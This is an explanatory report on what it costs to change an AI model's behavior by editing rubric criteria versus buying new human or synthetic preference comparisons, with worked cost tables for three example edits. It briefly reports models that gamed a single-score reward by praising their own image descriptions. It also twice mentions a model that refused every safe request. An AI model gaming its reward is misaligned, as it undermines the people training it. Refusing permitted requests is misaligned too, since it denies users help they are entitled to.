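The A100 is an older chip that usually rents for less, so the ARES figure is probably too high. RubricEM trained an 8-billion-parameter model, but each answer could involve ten web searches and more than 18,000 tokens. Training on a changed rule about apologies would need much shorter answers. RubricEM's total also counts time when chips sat idle. The team cut its main run from 32 chips to 16 after a week because outside services responded too slowly to keep them busy.

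Testing adds to these costs. The RubricEM team estimated that grading five runs at six checkpoints on 1,000 HealthBench questions would cost more than $3,000, and used 100 questions instead.

None of these runs used a model near the size of the leading commercial ones, which would cost the developer much more to train. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) describe the cost of human data as substantial compared with that of efficient fine-tuning for models under 10 billion parameters. They excluded larger models because the balance might be different.

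An update costs less if it trains only an adapter, a small set of added weights, and leaves the original model fixed. The most common kind is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. The survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) describes several studies in which reinforcement learning with adapters roughly matched full training, including one that improved the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about $9.

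Results with rubrics are less consistent. With GPT-4o mini as the grader, Liu, Harrington and colleagues got a HealthBench score of 0.295 from an adapter and 0.296 from full training. The adapter-trained model matched full training with answers less than half as long, which is an advantage because graders often favor longer answers. With a better reward based on two graders, full training reached 0.330 and the adapter stayed at 0.295. An adapter may be enough for a narrow edit, but these experiments tested only training for general medical ability.

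For a small edit, a developer might not need reinforcement learning. Raghavendra and colleagues found that with fewer than 1,000 examples, fine-tuning a base model only on good answers worked better than replacing some of those answers with preference data. GPT-4o wrote such answers to math problems for about 0.2 cents each. Because they tested base models, the result may not carry over to a finished assistant that has to change one behavior and keep the rest.

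A budget should also allow for failed runs. When Huang and colleagues rewarded small models with a single overall score instead of a rubric, the models learned to praise their own descriptions and said little about the image. One beat the untrained model in only 7.8% of comparisons. A rubric makes this failure less likely, but a badly worded criterion or an unbalanced set of prompts can still waste a run.

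Adding an edit costs much less if a training run is already scheduled. With 300 extra boundary prompts, eight answers to each and 20 criteria, the grader makes 48,000 more judgments, which cost about $7 with GPT-6 Luna. If two experts each spent a minute per prompt deciding which side of the boundary it belongs on, they would spend ten hours in total.

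## What do new human comparisons cost?

Most of what a developer spends on new human comparisons, before the next training run, pays for people's time. Published prices usually count only the minutes annotators spend choosing between answers, but a comparison project has seven parts:

1. *Writing the instructions.* Staff settle the hard cases and explain them to people who have never seen the policy. The first version may fail. When Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, piloted a single question about whether TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants, agreement was only 0.175, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They split the question in two and collected the labels that way.
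2. *Training the annotators.* Hakimi and colleagues recruited eight people and kept six. For the image comparisons in *HPSv3* (2025), candidates first had to judge at least 16 of 20 pairs correctly, with professional artists' choices as the standard.
3. *Collecting answers.* A model writes at least two answers to each prompt. This costs little, but a textbook chapter from the publisher Manning stresses that the answers should come from the model in training, so a stock of comparisons ages as the model changes.
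4. *Comparing the answers.* Many projects pay for several judgments of each pair. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, had three to five people judge each pair and explain their choice in a sentence or two.
5. *Auditing.* Someone has to read samples of the work to catch misunderstandings. Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026), in *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, gave students written guidelines and a video on labeling restaurant reviews. Two of them still rated every aspect of the restaurant, including ones the review never mentioned.
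6. *Discarding faulty work.* Wang and colleagues dropped a pair if any annotator rejected both answers, or if even the three closest judgments were far apart.
7. *Retraining the reward model.* The computing costs a few hundred dollars for a small reward model. The larger risk is that flawed comparisons waste the run that follows, as they did when OpenAI's first human-data model refused every safe request.

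Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA ended up with 40,476 usable pairs. At three judgments each, that required at least 121,000 judgments, from more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions.

Nathan Lambert, who wrote a textbook on training with human feedback, puts a typical contract for several batches of human data at about $500,000. In *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, he says buyers throw out much of the first batches while they narrow down their goals and methods. That price covers starting a project, and one more batch would cost much less. After a rule change, though, the developer still has to revise the instructions and get the annotators to drop the old rule. Lambert adds that vendors are short of supply and favor large budgets and known brands, so a small developer that wants only 500 comparisons may have trouble buying them at the usual price.

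### Pay rates and the price of one comparison

Crowdworkers are the cheapest annotators. Hakimi et al. and Donhauser et al. both paid £9 an hour, about $12, through the recruitment platform Prolific. In the TikTok study, Prolific's fee added another third, for a total of about $16 an hour.

Experts cost more, and their rates vary widely. On December 5, 2026, the job-listing site AITraining.jobs counted 3,262 advertised rates for AI training work, with a median of $50 an hour and a typical range of $35 to $150 (*AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, 2026). The site's *The AI Training Rate Card* lists platforms that pay experts in law, medicine and finance from $24 to $300 an hour. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters offered civil rights attorneys $400 an hour. These are the rates offered to workers, so a lab that hires through a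 vendor presumably also pays the vendor's margin.

The time a comparison takes varies as much as the pay. The first row below is the developers' estimate from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that trained reward models. The code rows combine the pay and expected pace in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026). The last row uses the time researchers recorded in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025).

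| Comparison | Time per judgment | Cost per judgment |
|---|---|---|
| General answers | 10 seconds to 5 minutes | $0.10 to $0.70 |
| Code, choice only | About 2 minutes | About €0.44 |
| Code, with written reasons | About 10 minutes | About €2.50 |
| Two long answers to a hard question | About 7 minutes | $1.40 at $12 an hour, $5.82 at $50 |

At $50 an hour, having three annotators compare each pair of the long answers would cost about $17 a pair. The cost of a comparison can therefore range from ten cents to more than $10, so a price is of little use without knowing who the annotators were and what they compared.

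Collecting comparisons also takes calendar time. Skywork's team of fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 a week, so 10,000 comparisons would have taken three to five weeks.

### Human and synthetic comparisons on the same budget

A developer can also have a language model make the comparisons. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared what a developer gains from spending the same amount on each kind of data.

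One paper priced a human comparison at $1.30. To make synthetic comparisons, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote conversations with two candidate answers, and a larger model voted 32 times on which answer was better. Each synthetic comparison cost $0.0102 for general helpfulness and $0.0194 for summarizing online posts, so one human comparison cost as much as 127 synthetic ones on the first task and 67 on the second. Nearly all of the synthetic cost was for voting. On the helpfulness task, where more than 100,000 conversations survived filtering, writing them cost under $16 and judging them cost $1,053. A single vote agreed with the majority about 92% of the time on that task, so a developer could probably spend much less by using fewer votes.

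The researchers trained Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, using base versions that had learned only to predict text. They fine-tuned each model on the winning answers, then trained it directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. The human pairs came from existing datasets, including the one by Wang and colleagues. The researchers tested both kinds of data at budgets of $100, $200, $300, $400 and $1,000, and also tested human data at $13,000, which buys 10,000 pairs. Another language model scored the results by comparing each trained model's answers with reference answers to 2,048 test prompts.

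At every budget tested, synthetic data did as well as or better than human data that cost the same. Most of the benefit came within the first few hundred dollars. After that, performance leveled off or fell. Olmo's win rate on helpfulness, for example, dropped from 87.6% to 79.4% when the budget reached $1,000.

Models trained on human data improved more slowly than those trained on synthetic data, but kept improving for longer. On helpfulness, human data beat the best synthetic result only at $13,000, and only for Llama and Qwen. On summarization, it never matched synthetic data. Qwen's win rate on summarization was 41% before training, fell to 20% with $300 of human data, and took $7,800 to recover. At $15,600 it reached 53%, still well below the result with synthetic data.

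Splitting $13,000 between synthetic and human data didn't help either. For Llama on summarization, synthetic data alone scored 72%, human data alone scored 59%, and every mixture scored between 52% and 56%.

The low-budget results partly reflect a shortage of data, since $1,000 buys only 769 human pairs, too few to turn a base model into a good assistant. A developer changing one behavior in a finished assistant may need far fewer pairs of either kind.

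Banerjee and colleagues calculated the $1.30 by dividing the reported crowdworker costs of a 2022 Anthropic project, at least $60,000, by the number of examples. It covers annotators' labor and none of the other six parts. The project was also red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful answers, so the figure is not the price of a plain comparison.

$1.30 is probably too low for the data from Wang and colleagues. In its general section, an average conversation and its two answers total about 6,000 characters, or roughly 1,000 words. Reading that takes about four minutes and costs 80 cents at $12 an hour, so three annotators would cost $2.40 before writing any reasons. Banerjee and colleagues found that their conclusions held for any price from $1.00 to $1.60, and a higher price would strengthen the case for synthetic data.

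The scoring is a weaker point because a language model judged the comparisons. Two of the researchers checked 50 comparisons per task by hand. The model's choices matched theirs about as often as they agreed with each other, but on summarization they agreed with each other only 60% of the time. The trained models and the model that wrote the synthetic answers were all small, so using a stronger model to write the answers could raise the level at which synthetic data stops helping.

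More important for criterion edits, none of the comparisons had to follow a new rule. The synthetic labels recorded which answer a model rated better in general, a judgment that language models have had plenty of opportunity to learn. If a developer narrows its policy on fiction about suicide, a model can compare stories under the new policy for a cent or two per comparison, but experts have to check its choices just as they would check a grader's. Banerjee and colleagues show that human comparisons are an expensive way to teach general preferences, but not that a model's comparisons would be right under an edited rule.

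Supporters of written criteria often seem to weigh them against an expensive alternative, collecting new human comparisons. A developer that has written down the new rule could have a model label pairs of responses according to it, as Anthropic did in 2022. This would avoid most of the human comparisons without using a rubric as the reward.

### Lawyers using both methods

Expert time is the main cost of checking a grader, so the total depends partly on whether experts work faster by comparing answers or by scoring them against criteria. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 practicing lawyers use both methods to judge AI-written work on 30 tasks, such as drafting counterarguments to a brief or listing questions for a first client meeting.

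For each task, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for outputs at three levels of quality, with excellent, good or intermediate depth, precision, completeness, clarity, judgment and nuance. A lawyer saw one output from each level and either scored all three with an expert-written rubric or compared them in pairs. No lawyer used both methods on the same task. The lawyers produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons in total.

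| Measure | Comparison | Rubric score |
|---|---|---|
| Median time | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |
| Cost at $125 an hour | $4.00 | $9.85 |
| Cost at $1,000 an hour | $32 | $79 |
| Higher-quality output preferred or scored higher | 66.9% | 54.2% |

Yang and colleagues valued the lawyers' time at $125 an hour for the 40 recruited by the data company Snorkel AI and $1,000 an hour for the 11 from large law firms, who were unpaid for many of their hours. Guessing would put the better output first half the time, so the rubric scores did little better than chance. When the researchers pooled all the judgments on each task, the ranking from comparisons had an average correlation of 0.91 with the intended ranking, compared with 0.15 for the ranking from rubrics.

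Comparisons thus took less time and came closer to the intended order. But the time difference probably overstates their advantage. Under either method, a lawyer read three outputs per task, and each output appeared in two of the three pairs. By the last pair the lawyer had already read all three, so comparing a pair of unread outputs would likely take more than 1.92 minutes. The rubric time also covers a full set of criteria. An expert checking one edited criterion would make only one of those verdicts, though they would still have to read the output.

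Length is a bigger problem, because the better output was also longer in 99.3% of pairs. To measure the effect of length, Yang and colleagues brought back 12 of the lawyers for 300 further comparisons. They kept each excellent output and replaced the other output with a new version that was longer than the excellent one. The lawyers then chose the excellent output 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%. Under a simple model in which being longer helps an output as much as being shorter hurts it, about 66% of the original advantage over chance is associated with length, with a 95% interval of roughly 44% to 94%.

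Some of the lawyers may have used length as a shortcut, because two minutes is very little time to judge two legal documents. But longer legal work often covers more exceptions, and the rewritten outputs may have been better as well as longer, so this doesn't prove that the lawyers were fooled.

The rubrics may also have been a poor match for the test. They came with the tasks from Harvey, a legal AI company, and were not written to detect the six qualities that the researchers varied. On about three-quarters of the criteria, outputs of different quality earned the same points. A rubric written for those qualities could do much better.

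Language models showed the same pattern. All eight models tested as graders put the better output first more often when comparing outputs than when scoring them with the rubrics. For GPT-5.4, much of the rubrics' weakness came from penalties that canceled the extra points earned by better outputs, and ignoring the penalties improved its rankings substantially. This edit to the criterion needed no new labels from lawyers, although the researchers needed a set of outputs with a known order to discover the problem.

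Yang and colleagues did not train a model with either kind of judgment, so a rubric that ranks whole documents badly might still be a useful reward for a narrow rule. Snorkel AI, which employs one of the researchers, supported the project. The company has an interest in demand for expert judgments, though it's not obvious which of the two methods would bring it more business.

### What a written rule can miss

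In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert explains that developers use people's choices as a stand-in for what people want from an answer, because they cannot write it down exactly. Lambert shows students two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by different models, and asks which is better. A rubric could check that each poem is short, hopeful and about a goldfish, and both would pass, but most readers would still prefer one of them.

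Yang and colleagues make a similar argument about legal work. An experienced lawyer may recognize persuasive force or good strategic judgment without being able to list what produces it. A rubric directs the lawyer's attention to qualities its writer anticipated, while a comparison leaves the lawyer free to notice others. The study's results fit this explanation but don't establish it, because they could also reflect length or badly matched rubrics.

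The same freedom makes a comparison hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues told annotators comparing code to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on those comparisons scored 54.8% on a coding test where only correctness counted and guessing would score 50%. The researchers suspect the extra considerations caused the low score. The choices alone don't show whether annotators preferred code because it was correct or because it was tidy.

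A reward model can learn a rule that nobody intended to teach it. In another test, the team's English reward model preferred a correct short answer to an incorrect short one 84.6% of the time, but only 59.8% of the time when the incorrect answer was long. For a reward model trained on their comparisons in other languages, the rate fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. The two groups of annotators worked from similar guidelines but for different vendors and on different prompts, and the researchers noticed that one vendor's annotators judged much more firmly than the other's. Buying the next batch of comparisons from a new vendor could therefore change what the reward model learns, even if the policy stays the same.

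Some choices may not reflect any settled preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer without having a real opinion, or form one on the spot based on how the question is asked. In their analysis of existing data, removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind would not fix this problem.

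Comparisons help less with a criterion edit than with goldfish poems, because the developer can already put the new rule into words. Suppose the new policy is that the model should decline a certain kind of story about suicide. If annotators see a moving, well-written story and a polite refusal, many will choose the story. To get comparisons that follow the policy, the developer has to tell annotators that the rule outweighs good writing, and a grader could apply the same instruction. Comparisons are more useful for questions the rule doesn't settle, such as which of two refusals sounds kinder.

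Recording reasons makes comparisons easier to reuse after an edit, since staff can find the choices that depended on the old rule. The time this adds depends on how annotators record their reasons. In the code study, annotators who wrote them out were expected to judge six pairs an hour, about a fifth of the pace implied by the short qualifying test. Marking the relevant passages in long answers only raised the time per pair from 419 seconds to 455, probably because the annotators had to read both answers closely anyway. A developer that expects to revise its policy should probably accept the extra 36 seconds per pair.

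## What do three example edits cost in total?

The cost of each route is a sum of the items already described:

cost of an edit = rule writing + (expert labels × time per label × wage) + prompts + grader tuning + training + final checks

cost of new comparisons = instructions + (pairs × price per pair) + reward-model training + prompts + training + final checks

If both methods end with retraining the chat model, most of these terms cancel, because the prompts and final checks are the same and writing a criterion takes about as long as writing instructions for annotators.

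The training terms don't cancel exactly, because a grader costs more to run than a reward model. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) reports that computing rewards took up a substantial share of training time, partly because the team had to wait for an outside grading service. The grading bill therefore needs its own term on the edit side. Setting the two totals equal gives the number of pairs at which they cost the same:

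break-even pairs = (expert labels × time per label × wage + grader tuning + grading − reward-model training) / price per pair

If the comparison route needs more pairs than this, the edit is cheaper.

### A calculation from published prices

Suppose an edit needs 400 expert labels and the other terms in the formula are negligible. Yang and colleagues report that lawyers take 4.73 minutes per rubric score and cost $125 an hour, so the labels would take 31.5 hours and cost about $3,940. The same money would buy about 3,030 crowd comparisons at the $1.30 each that Banerjee and colleagues estimate, or about 985 comparisons by the same lawyers at $4.00 each.

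The second figure doesn't depend on the lawyers' pay. When the same people could do either job, their wage cancels from both sides, leaving only the ratio of the two times: 400 × 4.73 / 1.92 = 985.

The 4.73-minute figure is probably too high for most edits, because it is the time taken to score a long legal document on a whole rubric. Checking whether a short refusal contains an apology might take 30 seconds. At that speed, the 400 labels would cost about $420, and the break-even would fall to 320 crowd pairs or 104 expert pairs.

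However, a single criterion is not always quick to check. For *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, two groups independently made each of the 2,458 labels, which took 500 person-hours in total. That is about six minutes per judgment of one criterion, including settling disagreements. The research reports averaged 7,100 tokens and the records of coding sessions 49,400, so the groups probably spent most of that time reading. The length of the answer can affect checking time more than the number of criteria does.

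### Inputs for the three edits

The first edit stops the model from apologizing when it refuses. The second lets it answer a type of request it used to refuse, such as a request for a broad overview of how car thieves operate. The third adds a clinical rule that only physicians can judge. In the table, P marks a published figure and A marks an assumption.

| Input | Drop apologies | Allow a refused request | Add a clinical rule |
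|---|---|---|---|
| Rule writing | 2 hours (A) | 8 hours (A) | 40 hours (A) |
| Answers labeled | 140 (A) | 200 (A) | 200 (A) |
| People labeling each answer | 1 (A) | 1 (A) | 3 (A) |
| Time per label | 30 seconds (A) | 2 minutes (A) | 5 minutes (A) |
| Labelers' hourly pay | $35 (P) | $100 (A) | $100 (P) |
| Sorting new prompts | None (A) | 10 hours (A) | 10 hours (A) |
| Grader tuning | 1 hour (A) | 8 hours (A) | 16 hours (A) |
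| Answers reviewed after training | 200 (A) | 700 (A) | 600 (P) |
| Time per review | 30 seconds (A) | 1 minute (A) | 5 minutes (A) |
| Price per pair | $1.30 (P) | $1.30 (P) | $9.60 (P, for three physicians) |
| Pairs needed | 1,000 (A) | 1,000 (A) | 1,000 (A) |

The $35 is what Cohere paid contractors in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026). The physicians' $100 comes from *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a study of software that writes medical notes. The staff rate, also $100 an hour, is an assumption. The $9.60 combines the physicians' pay with the lawyers' 1.92 minutes per comparison. The 600 clinical reviews are about a third of the 1,800 that OpenAI reported across three mental health topics.

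All three edits use the same training costs, for a model with about 8 billion parameters:

- *Training* costs $1,400. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, used about 750 hours on A100 chips (P), which rented for an average of $1.87 an hour in late November 2026 according to *PocketRL* (2026) (P).
- *Grading* costs $160, using published prices for a cheap grader (P) and a run with 6,700 prompts, eight answers to each and 20 criteria (A).
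- *Retraining the reward model* costs $300, for about 90 hours (A) on an H100 at $3.28 an hour (P).

The number of pairs is the least certain input. Banerjee and colleagues needed about 10,000 to train their base models, but changing one behavior in a finished assistant may take only a few hundred.

### The totals

| Cost | Drop apologies | Allow a refused request | Add a clinical rule |
|---|---|---|---|
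| Both routes: writing | $200 | $800 | $4,000 |
| Both routes: prompts | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Both routes: training | $1,400 | $1,400 | $1,400 |
| Both routes: final checks | $60 | $1,170 | $5,000 |
| Edit only: expert labels | $40 | $670 | $5,000 |
| Edit only: grader tuning | $100 | $800 | $1,600 |
| Edit only: grading | $160 | $160 | $160 |
| Comparisons only: 1,000 pairs | $1,300 | $1,300 | $9,600 |
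| Comparisons only: reward model | $300 | $300 | $300 |
| Total for the edit | $1,960 | $6,000 | $18,160 |
| Total for comparisons | $3,260 | $5,970 | $21,300 |
| Break-even number of pairs | 0 | 1,020 | 670 |

On these assumptions, editing the criterion is clearly cheaper than collecting new comparisons for the apology, costs about the same for the newly allowed request, and is about 15% cheaper for the clinical rule. Costs common to both routes make up 63% to 85% of the edit's total, so even a large saving on labels has a limited effect on the total.

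*Dropping apologies* takes little work because the old labels remain valid. Mu and colleagues' system treats an apology as a separate criterion, which the largest grader judged correctly 90.9% of the time. The 140 new labels are only a precaution. The developer spends most of the two hours of writing on side effects, such as whether soft refusals should keep their empathetic apology. To eliminate apologies, the developer also has to penalize them, because a model that already apologizes may continue if the rule only stops requiring it.

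For this edit, the comparison route could cost $1,960, the same as editing the criterion. A script could delete the apology from 1,000 stored refusals and mark the shorter version as the winner, without annotators.

*Allowing a refused request* costs more because people who know the policy have to sort 300 boundary prompts and label answers that the old rule prohibited. The near tie depends on the crowd price of $1.30 a pair. If the work needs annotators who know the policy well and charge $4.00 a pair, the break-even point falls from 1,020 pairs to about 330. The table also leaves out the cost of finding old comparisons in which a refusal won, which would now train the reward model to favor refusals that the new rule doesn't call for.

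*Adding a clinical rule* costs three times as much as allowing a refused request, mainly because of the physicians' time. The 40 hours of writing is a guess, and the best published figure is for a smaller task. The clinicians in the study by Shah and colleagues spent about 18 minutes, or $29.50, on each accepted rubric, but each rubric covered a single patient case. Of the 5,797 rubrics they created, 3,060 passed a test that required the grader to consistently score the clinician's favorite note above their least favorite. A developer should therefore expect some clinical criteria to fail when a grader applies them.

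### Which assumptions reverse the results

The next table shows the break-even number of pairs when one assumption is changed at a time. The edit is cheaper than 1,000 comparisons wherever that number is below 1,000.

| Changed assumption | Drop apologies | Allow a refused request | Add a clinical rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,020 | 670 |
| Pairs cost three times as much | 0 | 340 | 220 |
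| Labels take twice as long | 30 | 1,540 | 1,190 |
| The grader fails its test and needs 140 new labeled answers | 30 | 1,380 | 1,040 |
| The reward model needs only a small, nearly free update | 230 | 1,250 | 700 |
| A mid-range grader explains every verdict | 4,330 | 5,350 | 1,260 |

Only the expensive grader reverses the result for apologies. At the prices given earlier, it would cost $5,789 per run instead of about $160. Using a cheap classifier first and sending only the uncertain cases to a stronger grader can avoid most of that cost. *RubricSearch* (2026) did this with the classifier Jev and a Gemini model, which cut the estimated grading bill from $22.56 to $2.27. The trained model scored 68.1%, compared with 68.0% when the Gemini model graded everything. Using Jev alone cost even less but gave the lowest score.

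For the refused request, almost any change in the assumptions can change which method is cheaper. Collecting comparisons saves about $940 if 300 crowd pairs are enough, but editing the criterion saves about $1,270 if the developer needs 2,000. Developers should estimate how many pairs this kind of edit needs before choosing a method on cost alone.

The clinical result could also change easily. A single failed grader test adds $3,500 of physician time, which would make the edit slightly more expensive than 1,000 comparisons. The result depends just as much on the time per comparison, and 1.92 minutes may be too short for a difficult medical answer. Annotators in another study took seven minutes to compare two long answers. At that rate, three physicians would cost about $35 per pair, and the break-even point would fall to 185 pairs.

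Tripling physicians' pay to $300 an hour raises both totals but only lowers the break-even point from about 670 pairs to 570, because physicians do most of the work in both editing the criterion and collecting new comparisons.

Setting the label term to zero and letting a model clarify the new wording is reasonable for the apology edit, where the old labels still apply. Doing the same for the other two edits would save $670 and $5,000, but Han and Kim found that such clarification could make graders agree more with each other without bringing them closer to people's judgments.

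If a model makes the comparisons at about two cents a pair, 1,000 pairs cost $20. Both methods then include expert checks, so the label and tuning costs cancel as well. The remaining difference is trivial, with editing the criterion costing $160 for grading and new comparisons costing $320 for pairs and reward-model training.

### Spreading the cost of building the system

These totals are marginal costs, and building the system in the first place costs far more. A rough estimate for one like OpenAI's, with staff at $100 an hour, is $33,000:

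- 518 answers labeled on a whole rubric, at the lawyers' 4.73 minutes each: $4,100
- eight hours of tuning for each of the system's 21 criteria: $16,800
- 1,338 test prompts sorted by hand, at one minute each: $2,200
- 100 hours of engineering: $10,000

The counts of answers, criteria and prompts are published. This estimate assumes the hours for tuning, sorting and engineering, and also assumes that the lawyers' pace applies to chatbot answers. If every later edit costs as much as the one that allows a refused request, the average cost per edit falls as follows.

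| Edits sharing the system | Build cost per edit | Average total per edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $33,000 | $39,000 |
| 2 | $16,500 | $22,500 |
| 5 | $6,600 | $12,600 |
| 10 | $3,300 | $9,300 |

The average cannot fall below the $6,000 marginal cost. It also falls this quickly only if the edits share the grader and prompts. A clinical rule can reuse the software from a rule about car theft, but none of the labels.

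A company that already has trained annotators can weigh the build cost against its savings on each edit. At 1,000 pairs per edit, it would save about $1,300 on an apology edit and $3,140 on a clinical one, so the new system would pay for itself after 26 apology edits or 11 clinical edits. The system would never pay for itself on refused-request edits at the crowd price, but if each change to a refusal boundary needed 10,000 crowd pairs, it would do so on the third edit.

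The study by Shah and colleagues spread such costs over several uses, though the team was testing software rather than training a model. Twenty clinicians spent 919 hours on the work, worth about $92,000. The team used the same rubrics to test seven versions of its software, so the clinicians' work cost about $13,000 per version. But the median score rose from 84% to about 95%, and in the last three versions at least a quarter of the notes scored 100%. Rubrics that most answers satisfy can't do much to distinguish a good version from a better one, so the clinicians would eventually have to write harder ones.

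### Elapsed time

For a simple edit, the training run may take longer than the human work. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* reports a 25-hour run for an 8-billion-parameter model trained with fixed rubrics on health questions. A developer could drop apologies within two or three days, including a few hours for the rule and the final checks. Zhu and colleagues' 750 hours come to about four days when spread over eight chips.

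Large runs can take much longer. The main run in *RubricEM* lasted 20 days and ended when machines repeatedly hung and the team lost its place on the cluster.

Editing the criterion to allow a request that was being refused takes about as long as collecting new comparisons. Labeling 200 answers and tuning the grader takes about two working days, and a trained team like Skywork's could make 1,000 comparisons in two to four. Recruiting and training a new team would add weeks.

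How long a clinical edit takes depends on physicians' schedules. In the study by Shah and colleagues, clinicians worked 919 hours over five months, or about two hours each per week. At that pace, ten physicians would finish the 150 hours of work for the example's clinical edit in about seven weeks, and the 196 hours for the comparison route in about nine. Clinicians worked on OpenAI's much larger mental health update over what the company called "the last few months". OpenAI released the update on October 3, 2025, seven weeks after the version it replaced.

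### Finding a mistake after training

Some mistakes appear only in the trained model, as when OpenAI's first human-data model refused every safe request. The developer then pays to correct the reward, train again and repeat the final checks. For the newly allowed request, the cost of one such mistake would be:

| Repair | Correcting the reward | New run and checks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retune the grader and label 140 new answers | $1,270 | $2,730 | $4,000 |
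| Staff patch the comparisons in eight hours | $1,100 | $2,570 | $3,670 |
| Buy 1,000 new crowd pairs | $1,600 | $2,570 | $4,170 |

The three repairs cost nearly the same because the new run and checks account for about two-thirds of each total. A rule may still be quicker to correct, but correcting it saves little money unless the pairs are expensive. If one run in five fails, the expected cost of either route rises by about $800.

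The price of a run also affects how many labels are worth buying beforehand. At the November rental price, RubricEM's main run would cost about $34,000. Another 140 labels for a refusal rule cost $470, so they would be worth buying if they lowered the chance of wasting such a run by at least 1.4 percentage points. For the $1,400 run in the example, whose failure would waste $2,730 including grading and checks, the labels would have to lower that chance by 17 points.

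Training can cost even less. *PocketRL* describes training a 7-billion-parameter model on math problems for $4.71 with a single consumer graphics card, though a program can check math answers without a language-model grader. If rubric training became that cheap, a developer could sensibly label fewer answers before training and look for problems in the trained model instead. The main cost of a mistake would then be the final checks, which cost $5,000 each time for the clinical rule.

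## Does the labeling burden shrink or move to fewer experts?

The dollar cost of an edit doesn't show how many people a developer needs or who they are. At the rates used earlier, an hour of a physician's time costs about as much as eight hours of a crowdworker's, but far fewer people can do the physician's work. The labeling burden therefore has four measures, which can move in different directions:

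- *Labels:* how many judgments people record.
- *Hours:* how long they spend on them, including reading, discussion and review.
- *Money:* what that time costs, whether or not anyone sends a bill for it.
- *People able to do the work:* how many could make the judgments correctly if asked.

Supporters of written criteria usually count labels, and by that measure replacing tens of thousands of ratings with a few hundred is a real reduction, because nobody has to do the other ratings. Skeptics reply that the remaining labels are the hard ones, and that they fall to scarce specialists or the developer's own staff, whose time is rarely reported. For example, researchers labeled OpenAI's 518 answers, but the paper doesn't report how many hours they spent.

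Staff also take on work that isn't labeling. Chakrabarti and colleagues cite research by Jhaver and colleagues, who argue that automated moderation moves human labor into monitoring the system, reviewing appeals, explaining decisions and adjusting policies. Chakrabarti and colleagues' own method spared people most of the labeling, but they still call it "quite time consuming".

### Google's ad-safety experiment

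The most striking figures on the supporters' side come from Google's advertising business. Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, describe a way to choose the few ads that experts most need to see:

1. A language model reads a description of the policy, such as a definition of clickbait, and labels a very large set of ads. It makes many mistakes at this stage.
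2. Software groups similar ads, handling those labeled clickbait and those labeled benign separately. Where the two sets of groups overlap, the model is probably confused.
3. From each overlap, the software picks ads that are very similar but have different labels, and experts judge them.
4. Some of the expert labels go into fine-tuning the model, and the rest measure how well it agrees with the experts.
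5. The process repeats until the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with each other, or stops improving.

The team tried this with two small models on an easier and a harder task. For comparison, it also trained the same models on about 100,000 crowdsourced labels per task. The scores below measure agreement with experts, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Model and task | Crowd labels | Expert labels |
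|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion parameters, easier task | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 1.8 billion parameters, harder task | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, easier task | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, harder task | 0.23 | 0.38 |

Google's reported improvement of "up to 65%" is the rise from 0.23 to 0.38. The smaller model did no better with expert labels than with crowd labels, but it used less than 1% as much training data. Neither model came close to the experts' agreement with each other, which was 0.81 on the easier task and 0.78 on the harder one. The 10,000-fold reduction in the title refers to larger models in production, and the post gives no detailed results for them. In the experiments, the training data shrank by a factor of roughly 220 to 400.

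These gains depend on very consistent labels. Krause and Chang found that expert labels reliably beat crowd labels only when the experts' agreement was above 0.8. Their experts' agreement was just below that on the harder task, though the larger model still improved. Agreement between the crowdworkers' and experts' labels was only 0.59 and 0.41 on the selected ads.

The experiment changed both the choice of ads and the people labeling them. Krause and Chang don't report training a model on crowd labels for the selected ads, so some of the gain may come from better selection, which doesn't require experts. The low agreement on the harder task suggests that crowdworkers would have struggled with it.

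The figure of fewer than 500 examples also omits some of the experts' work. On the easier task, they labeled about 400 ads for training and another 250 for evaluation. If two experts judged each ad, they made about 1,300 judgments. Google doesn't report hours or pay, so the last two rows of the next table assume 30 seconds per crowd judgment at $12 an hour and two minutes per expert judgment at $100 an hour.

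| Measure, easier task | Crowd | Experts | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 100,000 | 400 | 250-fold |
| Judgments | 100,000 | 1,300 | 77-fold |
| Hours | 833 | 43 | 19-fold |
| Money | $10,000 | $4,300 | 2.3-fold |

Under these assumptions, the burden shrinks on every measure in the table, but the saving in money is about a hundredth of what the training-example count suggests. That saving disappears if an expert judgment takes more than about 4.6 minutes. The work also moves from crowdworkers to a smaller pool of people who know the policy well enough to agree on close calls.

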